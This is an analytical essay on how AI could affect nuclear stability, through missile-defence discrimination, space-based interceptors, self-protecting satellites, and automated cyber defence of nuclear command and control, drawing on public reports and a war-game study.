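AI has most to offer in discrimination, the step of telling warheads from decoys. In space, a light balloon flies alongside a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it down. Sensors can measure how each object spins, how fast it cools and how it reflects radar, and a learned model could combine these weak clues. But if the attacker makes the decoys match the warheads in everything the sensors can measure, no software can tell them apart. Air resistance separates the light decoys from the warheads on re-entry, but by then an interceptor has perhaps a minute left and can protect only a small area.

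The defence next has to decide which interceptor goes to which object. If each of ten interceptors can aim at any of ten objects, there are ten billion combinations, and a bad choice wastes shots. Software has long handled this kind of problem, so machine learning would mostly make the decision faster. After a person or an automated system authorises fire, the interceptor uses its own sensor to steer to the target. Better software can correct its aim until its steering fuel runs out.

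The last step, kill assessment, is working out whether the shot hit. It can save a lot of interceptors. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target and the defence faces 200 warheads. Firing two at every warhead uses 400 interceptors and destroys 96 percent of the warheads. If the defence instead fires one at each, sees at once which 40 have survived, and fires a second only at those, it destroys the same number with 240 interceptors. AI could speed up kill assessment, which is difficult because a hit produces a cloud of debris. However, the geometry often won't leave time for a second shot.

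### A few minutes of boost

A defence could avoid the decoy problem by hitting the missile while its engine burns. Army Recognition's *U.S. Golden Dome Could Require 7,800 Space Interceptors* explains that one hit at this stage removes all the warheads and decoys, because the missile has not yet released them.

A defence that strong would be hard to build. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* quotes CBO's reasoning. An intercontinental missile's boost phase lasts three to five minutes. To reach it in time, interceptors have to orbit low, at about 300 to 500 kilometres, where a satellite can't stay over one spot, so nearly all of them are out of reach at any moment. CBO estimated that keeping 20 interceptors within reach, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles, would take 7,800 satellites. Air drag would bring each one down after about five years,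 so the Space Force would need some 30,000 over two decades.

AI could reduce this number by shortening the delay between a missile's launch and the decision to fire. Let T be the time for which the missile's engine burns, t the delay before the defence fires, and v the interceptor's average speed. The interceptor's reach is then roughly

R = v × (T − t)

The area each satellite covers grows with the square of its interceptor's reach, R, so the number of satellites needed falls with the square of R. Suppose, for illustration, that the missile's engine burns for 180 seconds, the defence takes 60 seconds to fire, and the interceptor averages 5 kilometres a second. The interceptor can then reach 600 kilometres, and the defence needs 7,800 satellites to face the same ten missiles. If software cut the delay to 30 seconds, the reach would grow to 750 kilometres and the number of satellites could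 fall by 36 percent, to about 5,000. With no delay, the reach would be 900 kilometres, and the defence would still need about 3,500 satellites.

An opponent can cancel that gain by building missiles that burn for 150 seconds instead of 180, which would return a defence with a 30-second delay to a reach of 600 kilometres. It could also launch more missiles at once from the same region. CBO's constellation has 780 satellites for every missile it can engage in a single salvo. If the numbers grow in proportion, each extra missile would require about $17 billion of new satellites, not counting replacements. Defense One estimates that stopping any number of missiles from anywhere would require tens or hundreds of thousands of satellites.

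If a first strike damaged the opponent's command links, the opponent might launch its surviving missiles over several hours instead of all at once. That would make the retaliation easier to stop, because fresh space-based interceptors would come into range between launches. Space-based interceptors are therefore more useful to a state that has already attacked than to one defending against a first strike.

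### Warheads among decoys

The value of telling warheads from decoys depends on whether interceptors are scarce. Suppose that 200 warheads survive a first strike and the opponent launches them all, each with three decoys good enough to pass for warheads. The defence sees 800 objects. It has 600 interceptors and fires two at each object it engages, so it can engage 300. Each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, so if failures are independent, a pair has a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.2²).

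Without discrimination, the defence cannot tell warheads from decoys and chooses its targets at random. Of the 300 objects it engages, about 75 are warheads, and it destroys 72 of them. The other 128 of the 200 warheads arrive. With perfect discrimination and the same interceptors, the defence ignores the decoys, fires 400 interceptors at the 200 warheads and destroys 192. About 8 warheads arrive, and 200 interceptors are left over.

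| Illustrative case, with 200 warheads and 600 decoys | Warheads engaged | Warheads arriving |
|---|---|---|
| No discrimination, two interceptors per object | 75 | 128 |
| No discrimination, one interceptor per object | 150 | 80 |
| Software sorts 90 percent of warheads and decoys correctly | 180 | 27 |
| Perfect discrimination, independent failures | 200 | 8 |
| Perfect discrimination, both interceptors in a pair fail together | 200 | 40 |
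| Software takes every warhead for a decoy | 0 | 200 |

A defence that can't tell warheads from decoys does better to fire one interceptor at each of 600 objects than two at each of 300, because a second shot at the same object adds less than a first shot at a new one. Software that assigns interceptors well would choose this allocation even if the defence got no better at telling warheads from decoys.

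Imperfect discrimination also helps the defence considerably. If the software sorts 90 percent of each kind correctly, it flags 180 warheads and 60 decoys as warheads, and the defence has enough interceptors to fire two at each. About 27 warheads arrive, 20 of them because the software classified them as decoys. Buying more of the same interceptors then helps only if the defence fires them at objects that its software has classified as decoys.

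Even the best of these results leaves eight nuclear explosions. Whether a government would regard that as stopping retaliation depends on how much loss its leaders would tolerate, as discussed in the last section.

### When one mistake repeats

The figure of 8 assumes that interceptors fail independently, so a second interceptor usually succeeds when the first fails. Under that assumption, the chance that more than 20 of 200 warheads get through is less than one in ten thousand.

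Interceptors that share software may fail together. If whatever makes the first one miss also makes the second miss, firing two is no better than firing one, and 40 warheads arrive on average. Discrimination between warheads and decoys can fail in the same way, with worse consequences. Suppose the software is perfect against every decoy its developers know about, but there is a 10 percent chance that the opponent has a design that makes it useless. On average, 20 warheads would then arrive (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 128 = 20), but the actual number would be about 8 or about 128, and the defender would not know which until the war.

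The opponent might do better still by disguising the warheads, for instance inside balloons of the kind the software has learned to ignore. All the interceptors would then chase decoys, and all 200 warheads would arrive.

Learned software is especially vulnerable to decoys, because an opponent can search for designs that fool it and needs only one that works. As with early warning, developers have to train the software partly on simulated attacks. Flight tests cost too much to run enough of them to establish how reliable the system is. An interceptor that works only 75 percent of the time would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of passing ten tests in a row. The tests would also use decoys built by the defender rather than the opponent's.

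Using programs that rely on different sensors makes decoys less effective. If one program classifies objects by radar and another by infrared, a decoy has to fool both. If it has a 10 percent chance of fooling each, its chance of fooling both is 1 percent, provided the two programs' errors are independent. They would not be independent if both programs were trained on the same simulated decoys.

### Finding the weapons first

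A first strike would leave fewer than 200 warheads if AI could find submarines and mobile launchers. In Foreign Affairs in 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubted that AI would make a major power's retaliatory forces vulnerable enough to matter. Pimpale argues that a large enough lead in AI could make them that vulnerable. Much depends on how far better analysis can make up for weak signals.

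Better analysis could help a great deal in finding submarines. A navy might be looking for five of them in 10 million square kilometres of ocean, divided into 100,000 squares. Software that wrongly flags 1 percent of the empty squares would produce about 1,000 false alarms, too many to chase. If a better model cut the error rate to one in 10,000, there would be about ten, and the navy could check those. But the model needs some trace of the submarine. Navies search mainly by sound, because light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater. A modern submarine moving slowly can be quieter than the sea around it, and if its sound never reaches a microphone, software can't recover it.

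Mobile launchers are easier to see but harder to hit. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents. In that time, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel up to 20 kilometres in any direction, so the area it could be in covers more than 1,200 square kilometres. The attacker needs satellites overhead to track it until the warhead lands. This is the orbital coverage problem again, though radar satellites can see from much higher than an interceptor can strike. AI could predict which roads a launcher is likely to take, or recognise it under camouflage, but it can't detect one in a tunnel, and the opponent can use dummy launchers as well as dummy warheads.

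Finding and sinking submarines would make missile defence much easier. Suppose that 160 of the 200 surviving warheads are split equally between two submarines, and the attacker sinks one of them. That leaves 120 warheads with 360 decoys. Even if the interceptors cannot tell warheads from decoys, they destroy 72 warheads as before, and the number that get through falls from 128 to 48. With software that sorts 90 percent of objects correctly, it falls to about 16. The combination could therefore alarm the other side even if neither the submarine search nor the missile defence were perfect.

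The case for a large lead is strongest if the leading state can keep its advantage secret, because its opponent would then keep patrolling in the old way and building decoys designed to fool the old software. But the sensors needed to cover an ocean have to be manufactured, laid, powered and repaired, and a rival may notice. The rival can respond without understanding the software, by sending more submarines to sea, keeping them close to home, moving launchers more often or adding warheads. A small nuclear power such as North Korea has fewer of these options than Russia, and better search would affect it much earlier.

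The attacker would also need to be sure that every part of its strike would succeed at the same time. If it has a 90 percent chance of finding and sinking each of five submarines, and the chances are independent, it has only a 59 percent chance of sinking all five. A single surviving submarine may carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities, and the attacker cannot rehearse the whole operation against a real opponent.

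### How Russia and China have responded

In a joint statement in May 2025, soon after the United States announced Golden Dome, China and Russia called it "deeply destabilizing" and accused the United States of rejecting the link between offensive and defensive arms. China has also said that the shield would turn space into a war zone.

Russia's objection is much older than the programme. The Congressional Research Service recounts that the Johnson and Nixon administrations thought a defence against a large Soviet attack infeasible and preferred to negotiate limits. The Senate approved the resulting Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972 by 88 votes to 2. After the United States withdrew from it in 2002, Russian negotiators sought a legally binding guarantee that American defences would not target their strategic forces, but never got one. In 2018 Vladimir Putin announced new nuclear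 weapons meant to counter American missile defences. Russia's newer weapons include a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed torpedo, and better discrimination in space would not help stop the torpedo.

China has tripled its arsenal since 2020, according to Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton's commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*. In 2021 it tested a system that puts a warhead into orbit so that the warhead could approach from an unexpected direction. Most of this growth came before Golden Dome was announced in January 2025, so Golden Dome cannot have caused it. Earlier American defences may have contributed. Russia said in 2018 that American defences had contributed to its own weapons development, though governments also find it convenient to blame a rival for weapons they wanted to build anyway.

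CBO thought Russia and China could already overwhelm the system it priced by launching many missiles at once, but might still enlarge their arsenals to make sure they could continue to do so. In CSIS's *Golden Dome and Strategic Stability* (2025), a recorded discussion, the nuclear policy scholar Heather Williams notes that Chinese and Russian commentary also mixes concern with doubt, condemning the shield as a bid for supremacy while questioning whether American industry can deliver it.

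### Should the United States accept vulnerability?

Critics say that such a shield would waste money and make war more likely. The Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* calls it "expensive, ineffective, and destabilizing" and recommends that Congress end its funding. Even an ineffective shield can be destabilising, because rivals have to plan for the possibility that it works. CBO declined to predict the strategic effects because they depend on how an adversary perceives the defence and responds to it.

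Swope and Dalton reject balance as a goal. They argue that stability based on mutual vulnerability requires rivals who want it, and that Russia and China don't. They conclude that the United States should seek superiority through defensive weapons. They expect opponents to develop countermeasures but don't see that as a reason to hold back, just as better radar wasn't a reason to give up stealth aircraft. They also find it hard to imagine Russia or China launching a massive first strike because the United States had decided to build a missile shield.

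They are surely right about that, but the danger described earlier arises in a crisis, when the shield already exists and war seems likely. The comparison with stealth has a similar weakness. Responding to stealth aircraft with better radar doesn't make a nuclear launch more likely, but a country that responds to a missile shield by preparing to launch on warning exposes both sides to its false alarms.

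Tom Karako, who directs missile defence research at CSIS, defends the programme more modestly. In the CSIS discussion he said that a shield against everything was "not possible", and predicted that the real design would be limited and stabilising. Guetlein's announcement ten months later confirmed that Epic 1 would be limited. A thin shield over Washington and a few command centres would make it harder for an enemy to disarm the country by killing its leaders, but would leave Russia's ability to retaliate largely intact. The Heritage Foundation made a similar argument in the 1980s, that defences take away an attacker's confidence. The argument applies less well to Epic 2, whose size has not been announced.

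Asked whether Golden Dome would be destabilising, Williams said she didn't know, because she didn't know what Golden Dome was. More disclosure would help other governments assess the hardware, since they can count silos and watch satellite launches, but it would help less with software. In the example above, an update to the discrimination program cuts the number of arriving warheads from 128 to 8 without adding any interceptors. A rival's satellites would detect no change, and its planners would have to decide how much of that improvement to assume.

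## Do self-protecting satellites reduce the incentive to strike first in space?

Striking first in space means disabling an opponent's satellites before it can disable yours. This could make a nuclear first strike easier, because a government that has lost its warning satellites may not see missiles coming. Spreading the work of a few satellites over hundreds makes attacking them less rewarding. Satellites that dodge or shoot back on their own are a more doubtful improvement, since they may respond to something that was not an attack.

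### Why space seemed to reward the first move

Anyone with a good radar or telescope can work out where a satellite will be tomorrow. Most satellites carry little fuel and no armour because every kilogram is expensive to launch. Nobody can repair them quickly, and some do jobs that no other satellite can take over. An attacker therefore knows where to aim and roughly what a hit will achieve.

Morgan (2010) warned in *Deterrence and First-Strike Stability in Space*, a RAND monograph, that first-strike stability in space might be eroding, because potential enemies understood how much American forces relied on satellites and more of them were acquiring ways to interfere with those satellites. In a review of the monograph, Eric Sayers describes the history behind this warning. American satellites at first mainly supported nuclear forces, and neither superpower could do much to the other's satellites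 short of exploding a nuclear weapon in space. This slightly overstates how safe satellites were, since the Soviet Union was already building satellites that could attack others in the 1960s. Later, American conventional forces came to depend on satellites too, which gave an enemy a reason to attack the satellites in a conventional war.

Morgan saw that losing satellites would be much less terrible than losing cities, so the fear of retaliation would restrain an attacker less. He wanted the United States both to threaten punishment and to reduce what an attack could achieve. One of his proposals was to put American military equipment on allies' satellites, so that an attacker would have to take on several countries at once.

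Moving first is an advantage only if it leaves the first mover better off than waiting would. McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas use this test in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, much as Kent did for nuclear war. They distinguish being first to manoeuvre from being first to use a weapon. A spacecraft may have to get close to its target before it can attack, so an approach made only to take photographs can look like preparation for an attack. They cite one analyst's fear that Chinese "space stalkers" could move beside several critical satellites and attack them almost simultaneously, leaving no time to save them.

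Specialists disagree about how strong the attacker's advantage is. CNA (2025), an American defence research organisation, thinks that even a temporary advantage could encourage one side to act first. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, argues that states wrongly believe attackers have the advantage, and that this belief drives them into self-defeating policies. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that better tracking and more mobile spacecraft favour the attacker. The advantage depends largely on the target, since a single large spy satellite is far easier to attack than a network of several hundred small ones.

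### Warning satellites with two jobs

The most dangerous targets are the satellites that watch for missile launches. American infrared satellites often detect a launch within seconds of ignition, according to Military Times' *Space warfare in 2026* (2026). They look for nuclear missiles aimed at the United States but can also detect the conventional missiles an enemy would fire at ships and airbases in a regional war. Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* reports that James Acton uses these satellites as an example of entanglement.

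Suppose China fires conventional missiles at an American base in the Pacific. The satellites detect each launch, which helps the base's defences find the missiles. China could blind the satellites to get more missiles through, with no intention of starting a nuclear war. But a country planning a nuclear attack on the United States would also want to blind them first, so American leaders would have to guess whether a nuclear attack was coming.

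They might feel pressure to escalate even if they guessed correctly. Without the satellites, they would be less able to intercept missiles if the war later turned nuclear. They might therefore bomb the launchers and lasers that threatened the remaining satellites, and some of those could be deep inside China. Beijing could mistake that for an attack on its nuclear forces.

Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) found that warning satellites and ground radars appear vulnerable to non-nuclear weapons, including anti-satellite missiles, precise conventional missiles and perhaps cyber weapons. No country has attacked another's warning satellites in a war, so nobody knows how leaders would react. The argument is based on the satellites' two jobs and their small number.

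### What had reached orbit by late 2026

Rerouting around lost satellites is the furthest developed of the new defences. The US Space Development Agency is building a constellation for this, the Proliferated Warfighter Space Architecture. Chip's *Niczym Starlink dla wojska. USA budują setki satelitów, które mają śledzić pociski* (2026) reports that a launch on 10 October 2026 brought the number of satellites in orbit from the first main batch to 84. The agency plans between 300 and more than 500 communications satellites, at heights of 750 to 1,200 kilometres. Laser links connect each satellite to its neighbours, so software can reroute messages if one is lost. A separate layer will detect and track missiles, and the agency ordered 72 more satellites for it in late 2025, for launch from 2029.

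SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which provide civilian communications, have for years steered around debris and other spacecraft without waiting for an operator, using tracking data sent from the ground. Avoiding a weapon is harder. A satellite in low orbit that changes its speed by one metre a second will be about 17 kilometres from its expected position after one orbit, which takes about an hour and a half. After ten minutes it will be only about 600 metres away from that position, and a weapon with its own sensor can correct for that. Software therefore helps more by recognising a threat an hour earlier than by reacting a few seconds faster.

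AI-assisted tracking is supposed to provide earlier recognition. The Defense Innovation Unit's 2026 tender was for such software, but a tender is still some way from a working system. Since at least 2014, the United States has flown inspection satellites near geostationary orbit, where many warning and communications satellites sit. Military Times' *Space Force picks two companies to build new ‘space-to-space’ satellites by 2028* (2026) reports that Northrop Grumman and True Anomaly won contracts in September 2026 for the next generation, which will photograph objects in that orbit at close range and is due to launch by 2028. True Anomaly calls its spacecraft autonomous. An American experiment called Tetra-5 was to test autonomous approach, docking and inspection. Interfax-Ukraine's *Космічні сили США в 2026 році запустять супутники для тестування орбітального дозаправлення* (2026) listed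 it among the missions planned for 2026.

A satellite could also detect interference itself. Jamming raises the radio noise in its receiver, a laser floods its camera with light, and an intruder may send commands that don't fit the usual pattern. A machine-learning model might distinguish these signs from the effects of a solar storm or a failing part. Governments seldom reveal how well their military satellites can do this, so public sources are a poor guide to what is in service.

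Escorts are mostly still proposals. Astroscale, a Japanese company that inspects and removes space debris, wants European governments to share a fleet of small guard satellites. According to BuzzArena's *Des pays européens envoient des "gardes du corps" dans l'espace*, each could watch over two or three allied satellites, and the first could be ready in less than three years. The company has some relevant experience, having brought a spacecraft within about 15 metres of an abandoned rocket stage in 2024. But Spider's Web's *Satelity dostaną własnych ochroniarzy. Europa stworzy kosmiczną flotę eskortową* (2026) notes that Astroscale has not explained how an escort would physically stop an intruder.

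### How much a first blow would achieve

In *Seizing the Orbital High Ground*, Goswami (2026) thinks that spreading military functions over hundreds of satellites lowers the risk of a disabling first strike. Suppose, for example, that an attacker has 18 anti-satellite weapons, each with an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. If the opponent relies on six satellites, firing three weapons at each gives the attacker about a 95 percent chance of destroying all six. If the opponent relies on 300 satellites, the same weapons would destroy about 14 of them, or 5 percent.

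A constellation also changes its owner's reasoning about striking first. Suppose a state with a few large satellites would lose 20 percent of its satellite services if it struck first, because the opponent could still hit back, and 80 percent if the opponent struck first. On those numbers alone, it should strike if it thinks an attack is more than 25 percent likely (20 ÷ 80). If a constellation cuts both losses to a tenth, to 2 and 8 percent, the break-even probability is still 25 percent because the ratio between the losses is the same. A missile shield that stops a fixed share of warheads also leaves this ratio unchanged.

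But starting a war in space does other harm, such as creating debris, angering allies and risking nuclear retaliation, and this harm doesn't shrink when a state buys more satellites. If a state's leaders rate it as equal to losing another 10 percent of satellite services, the state with a few large satellites should wait unless it thinks an attack is more than 37.5 percent likely. The state with a constellation would lose the equivalent of 12 percent of its services by striking and at most 8 percent by waiting, so fear for its satellites gives it no reason to strike. It might still strike to cripple the opponent's forces on the ground, though the opponent's own constellation would make that harder.

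The war in Ukraine offers some evidence. Russian forces have repeatedly tried to jam and hack Starlink, which Ukrainian troops use for communications, and have mostly caused only short or local outages. Russia has not tried to shoot the satellites down, so the war has not tested how well they would withstand attempts to destroy them.

Having many satellites gives little protection against a fault they all share. In July 2025 a failure in SpaceX's own software cut off Starlink users around the world for about two and a half hours, although the satellites were undamaged. An attacker who could cause such a failure wouldn't need 300 weapons. Ground stations are another weak point, and there are far fewer of them than satellites.

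A nuclear explosion in orbit could also damage hundreds of satellites at once. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for this purpose. Such a weapon would harm Russia's own satellites too, but McClintock and his colleagues point out that Russia depends on space much less than the United States does. A constellation that withstands ordinary weapons may therefore make a nuclear weapon more attractive to a country with few satellites to lose. China depends on satellites more each year, so it has more reason to hold back.

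Many important satellites are not part of a constellation. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America's Intelligence Satellites are Proliferating* criticises the United States for protecting its communications network while its largest spy satellites remain few, expensive and exposed. The same is true of the big warning satellites until enough of their smaller replacements are working.

The new constellation could make entanglement worse in one respect. Its communications satellites will carry both Link 16, the tactical data network that NATO aircraft and ships use, and data from the missile-tracking satellites. An enemy who wanted only to cut fighter aircraft off from Link 16 would also be attacking part of the missile warning system. But losing two or three of these satellites should alarm American leaders less than losing one of the large ones, because the United States could still detect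 a launch.

### When an automatic defence reacts

In October 2026 the Russian military satellite Kosmos 2612 spent several days manoeuvring near ICEYE-X36, a radar satellite designed by a Finnish company that supplies images to Ukraine. BuzzArena puts one encounter at about 500 metres. Spider's Web also reports a distance of a few hundred metres, but adds that one monitoring system put the closest approach at 26 metres, a figure of uncertain accuracy. Nobody found signs of a physical attack.

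If ICEYE-X36 had been programmed to treat anything within 100 metres as hostile, it would have done nothing based on one set of tracking data and fled or fired based on the other. Better sensors would reduce this problem, but Carnegie Corporation of New York reports that there were 15,454 active satellites in April 2026 and that no single authoritative record shows where everything in orbit is.

A mistaken dodge is much less serious than a mistaken shot because it usually wastes only some fuel, but it can still cause trouble. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that Starlink satellites had twice come close enough to its space station that year to force the station to move. It said one of the satellites had kept manoeuvring unpredictably. The United States replied that it had seen no significant risk of collision. The two governments were at peace and had weeks to exchange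 letters. If the spacecraft had been military and the countries close to war, China's controllers might have had only minutes to decide whether the manoeuvre was an attack.

Automatic counter-fire also needs a definition of attack, and most hostile acts in space do not destroy their targets. According to Military Times, American officials say satellites face jamming, laser dazzling or cyberattacks daily or almost daily. A system that answered all of these with force would start a war almost at once, while one that answered only physical attacks would leave most of the interference unanswered. In *A Framework of Deterrence in Space Operations*, Flanagan, Martin and colleagues recommend carefully calibrated retaliation, not necessarily of the same kind as the attack. Calibrating it requires political judgement, and a satellite's software would have little of the information needed for that.

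An opponent could exploit automatic defences by repeatedly approaching a satellite to make it use up its fuel. A warning satellite that closes a shutter to protect its camera from a laser cannot see missile launches until the shutter reopens, so a harmless flash might cause a brief gap in warning. Letting the satellite move by itself but leaving the shutter to an operator would avoid some of these problems, if the operator has time to act.

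Escorts have a related problem, because a craft that can push an intruder away can push any satellite away. If each side sends escorts to its important satellites in a crisis, some will end up close to the other side's satellites, and both governments may worry about who will be in position first. Russia already fears an American first strike in space, and Breaking Defense's *Fearing US hostility, Russia could escalate early in a space conflict* (2025), which reports on a RAND study, calls those fears "inflated". Fleets of armed escorts would probably add to them.

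### Interceptors as weapons and as targets

Golden Dome's planned space-based interceptors could also attack satellites. *Space Force's Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability*, an April 2026 release from the U.S. Space Force, describes interceptors that could hit missiles during the boost phase, while they coast through space, or while they glide. An interceptor that can find and hit a cold warhead in space should be able to hit a satellite, which is usually larger and follows a predictable path. An interceptor built only to home in on a rocket's bright exhaust might have more trouble finding a satellite.

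Space4Peace's *Star Wars redux*, published on a campaign site, claims that such interceptors could even reach geostationary orbit. This is physically possible. An interceptor starting 400 kilometres up would have to gain about 2.4 kilometres a second and would take about five hours to get there. With an extra 5 kilometres a second it could arrive in about 80 minutes, but it would still need power and guidance for much longer than it would to intercept a missile. A large warning satellite there would have some time to move, while a satellite in a nearby low orbit might have only minutes.

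Some American writers see this as an advantage. The Modern War Institute's *From Shield to Spear* suggests using space-based interceptors to blind China's sensors and cut its command networks. In their CSIS commentary, Swope and Dalton respond to the charge that the interceptors are offensive by arguing that any weapon can be offensive or defensive, depending mainly on how it is used. But Chinese planners cannot know in advance how the United States will use the interceptors, and proposals like the Modern War Institute's give them reason to expect an attack.

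An opponent may also want to destroy the interceptors early. In the Congressional Budget Office's design, only about 20 of the 7,800 interceptors would be within reach of a given launch area at any moment. Destroying those 20, about 0.25 percent of the constellation, would remove all of its protection over that area.

The gap would not last. If each interceptor can reach 600 kilometres, as in the earlier example, it passes over the area in about three minutes, and others soon replace it. To use the gap, an opponent would have to launch its missiles almost immediately. The United States would therefore have good reason to treat an attack on the interceptors as the start of a nuclear attack, even if the opponent meant it only as a warning.

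The danger increases if the opponent fears an American first strike. The opponent would need its anti-satellite weapons to clear a path for its retaliation, but the first strike might destroy them on the ground, so it would have a reason to use them before the strike came. Hiding them on mobile launchers would reduce that incentive, as it does for nuclear missiles. The interceptors might also defend themselves by shooting down anti-satellite missiles on the way up, but each shot would leave one fewer interceptor to stop the nuclear missiles that followed.

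## Does automated cyber defence make nuclear forces safer from a disarming attack?

A state planning a first strike doesn't have to destroy every enemy missile if it can stop the launch orders from arriving. Automated cyber defence should make that harder, because software can find and repair weaknesses before an attacker uses them. But fast repair also gives an attacker who has already found a weakness a reason to use it before it is repaired. Some forms of defence involve breaking into the opponent's networks, which looks much like preparing a first strike.

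### How a cyber attack could help a first strike

Hays (2026) explains in *On the Precipice* that American nuclear command must ensure that a genuine presidential order always gets through and that nobody can use a nuclear weapon without one. An attacker preparing a first strike would want to block such an order, or keep the president from learning in time that one was needed.

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider (2026) argues that how hard it would be to disable a launch-warning network depends largely on how the network is built. American launch warning once relied on a few satellites, so losing even one or two would have been a disaster. Today it uses many sensors of different kinds, and an attacker would need a separate way into each kind. But the sensors all send their data to a few processing centres. An attacker might cut a centre's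 power or cooling, or tamper with its security system so that staff can't get in. Generators and manual backups would probably restore the centre before long, so the attacker would gain little unless its own missiles were ready to launch.

Cutting off orders at their source would do more damage. Only a few command posts can send a launch order, because governments want to prevent a rogue officer from sending one. To reach a command post, an attacker would have to tap fibre-optic cables on the opponent's soil or intercept encrypted radio and satellite links. The attacker could also tamper with the weapons, for example by planting a fault in a computer chip that many missiles share. Getting into the supply chain would take years, but Schneider thinks a state with lasting access to many weapons might risk a first strike, confident that the opponent could not retaliate.

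Schneider considers attacks that corrupt data but leave systems running both the most likely kind and the most dangerous, because a few unexplained errors may lead operators to distrust everything on their screens. Such an attack would be a poor tool for a planned first strike, though, since an attacker can't predict whether confused opponents will hesitate or launch. Schneider's main worry here is an accidental nuclear launch.

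In a disarming first strike, the attacker must block every route for launch orders, while the defender needs only one order to reach one submarine. This reverses the usual rule, repeated in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) from the Washington think tank CNAS, that defenders must protect everything while attackers need to succeed only once. If orders can travel by four independent routes and the attacker has an 80 percent chance of blocking each, its chance of blocking all four is 41 percent. If the routes instead run on the same software and share a flaw, that chance could be as high as 80 percent.

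### What old equipment protects

Much of the American system dates from before the internet. Until 2019, the Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a computer system that relayed messages to nuclear forces. A hacker abroad can't reach a machine with no outside connection, and few people still know how to write code for such old computers.

Isolation is never complete, however. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, got into a plant with no internet connection, probably on a USB drive. An isolated system still needs spare parts, maintenance and occasional updates, and any of these can introduce malware. Old equipment also breaks down without being attacked. In October 2010 the US Air Force lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for most of an hour and later blamed a badly installed circuit card. During a crisis with Russia, the same fault might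 have looked like the start of an attack.

The United States is replacing much of this equipment. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) puts the cost of the programme that began in 2017 at more than $77 billion. Hays expects digital equipment to be faster and more resilient, but warns that it brings software and supply-chain weaknesses that the analogue systems lacked or had in a different form. Digital equipment can also record who has logged in and what they changed, which an analogue relay can't, so a defender is more likely to notice an intruder.

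Keeping nuclear networks separate from ordinary military ones also carries a risk, because an attacker who gets into a separate network knows it has reached nuclear systems. Schneider therefore expects separate, centralised networks to be the most tempting targets for a deliberate first strike, while shared ones make it more likely that someone will damage nuclear forces by mistake. She prefers many overlapping links and command posts, although they are the most expensive option. Hardening a few central ones costs less, but a government can't verify that the protection will hold.

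### A flaw that may not last

Unlike a missile, a secret flaw in an opponent's software may become useless once the opponent learns of it, because the opponent can repair it. A state that has found such a flaw therefore can't openly threaten to use it, and can't be sure it will still be there next month. Schneider and her co-authors quote the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, who argue that this "fleeting advantage" pushes a state to mobilise its other forces before the chance disappears. Lindsay's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, published by the Nautilus Institute, adds that attacks of this kind give states a rational incentive to misrepresent the balance of power in a crisis. The state that knows about the flaw keeps it secret, and the other side bargains as if its missiles will work.

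Such a flaw could also make up for a weak missile shield. In the earlier example, 200 of the opponent's warheads survive a first strike and the shield stops 150, so 50 arrive. If the attacker can also exploit a flaw that keeps orders from reaching half of the 200, only 100 take off and the shield stops them all. If exploiting the flaw doesn't work during the attack, 50 still arrive. The attacker can't test it on the real system beforehand without some risk that the opponent will discover it.

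Automated repair makes an attacker less likely to have a usable flaw when a crisis begins, but puts more pressure on an attacker that does have one to strike before it is repaired. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker finds a usable flaw once every 20 months on average, and that the defender has a 10 percent chance of repairing each one in any month. The attacker then has at least one working flaw about 38 percent of the time. If software raises the monthly chance of repair to 50 percent, this falls to about 7 percent. But an attacker that has a working flaw at the start of a ten-day crisis now has a 21 percent chance of losing it before the crisis ends, up from about 3 percent.

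Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer tested how people respond to that temptation in a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear rival. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the rival from launching its nuclear weapons, some learned that the rival had one against them, some were in both positions and some in neither.

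In the milder of two scenarios, no team used nuclear weapons. In the other, the rival had invaded and was considering nuclear use. In that scenario, 21 percent of teams with the cyber weapon and no weakness of their own used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 percent of teams with both the weapon and a weakness. No team without the cyber weapon did. Almost 90 percent of the teams with the weapon put their nuclear forces on alert.

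Teams that knew only of their own weakness were the most restrained, partly because they doubted that their missiles would launch. But many vulnerable teams protected their ability to retaliate by giving launch authority to lower commanders or to automatic systems. One team told its commanders to answer a successful attack on NC3 with nuclear weapons, even if no nuclear attack had taken place.

These results come with large caveats. The researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically powerful, and no live opponent responded to the teams' moves. A typical group had fewer than 30 teams, so 21 percent is only about six teams. Still, the game suggests that much of the benefit of cyber defence would come from making rivals less confident, and that a state sure of its own command links would have less reason to delegate launch authority in advance.

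### What automated defence does

Automated defence starts with searching a state's own software for flaws and badly chosen settings. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes the institute trying this on its own cloud systems. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. Scharre and Depp noted that the Pentagon is already bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications, but little is public about what the software does there.

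Once the software has found a flaw, it can write a repair, test it and install it. Installing repairs automatically is riskier in a nuclear system than in an office. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A similar mistake in a nuclear system could disconnect more missiles than any hacker could. Military engineers therefore have to test each repair thoroughly to make sure it neither blocks a genuine order nor lets a false one through. If AI finds flaws faster than engineers can test the repairs, the government will have a growing list of known but unrepaired weaknesses that foreign spies would want to obtain.

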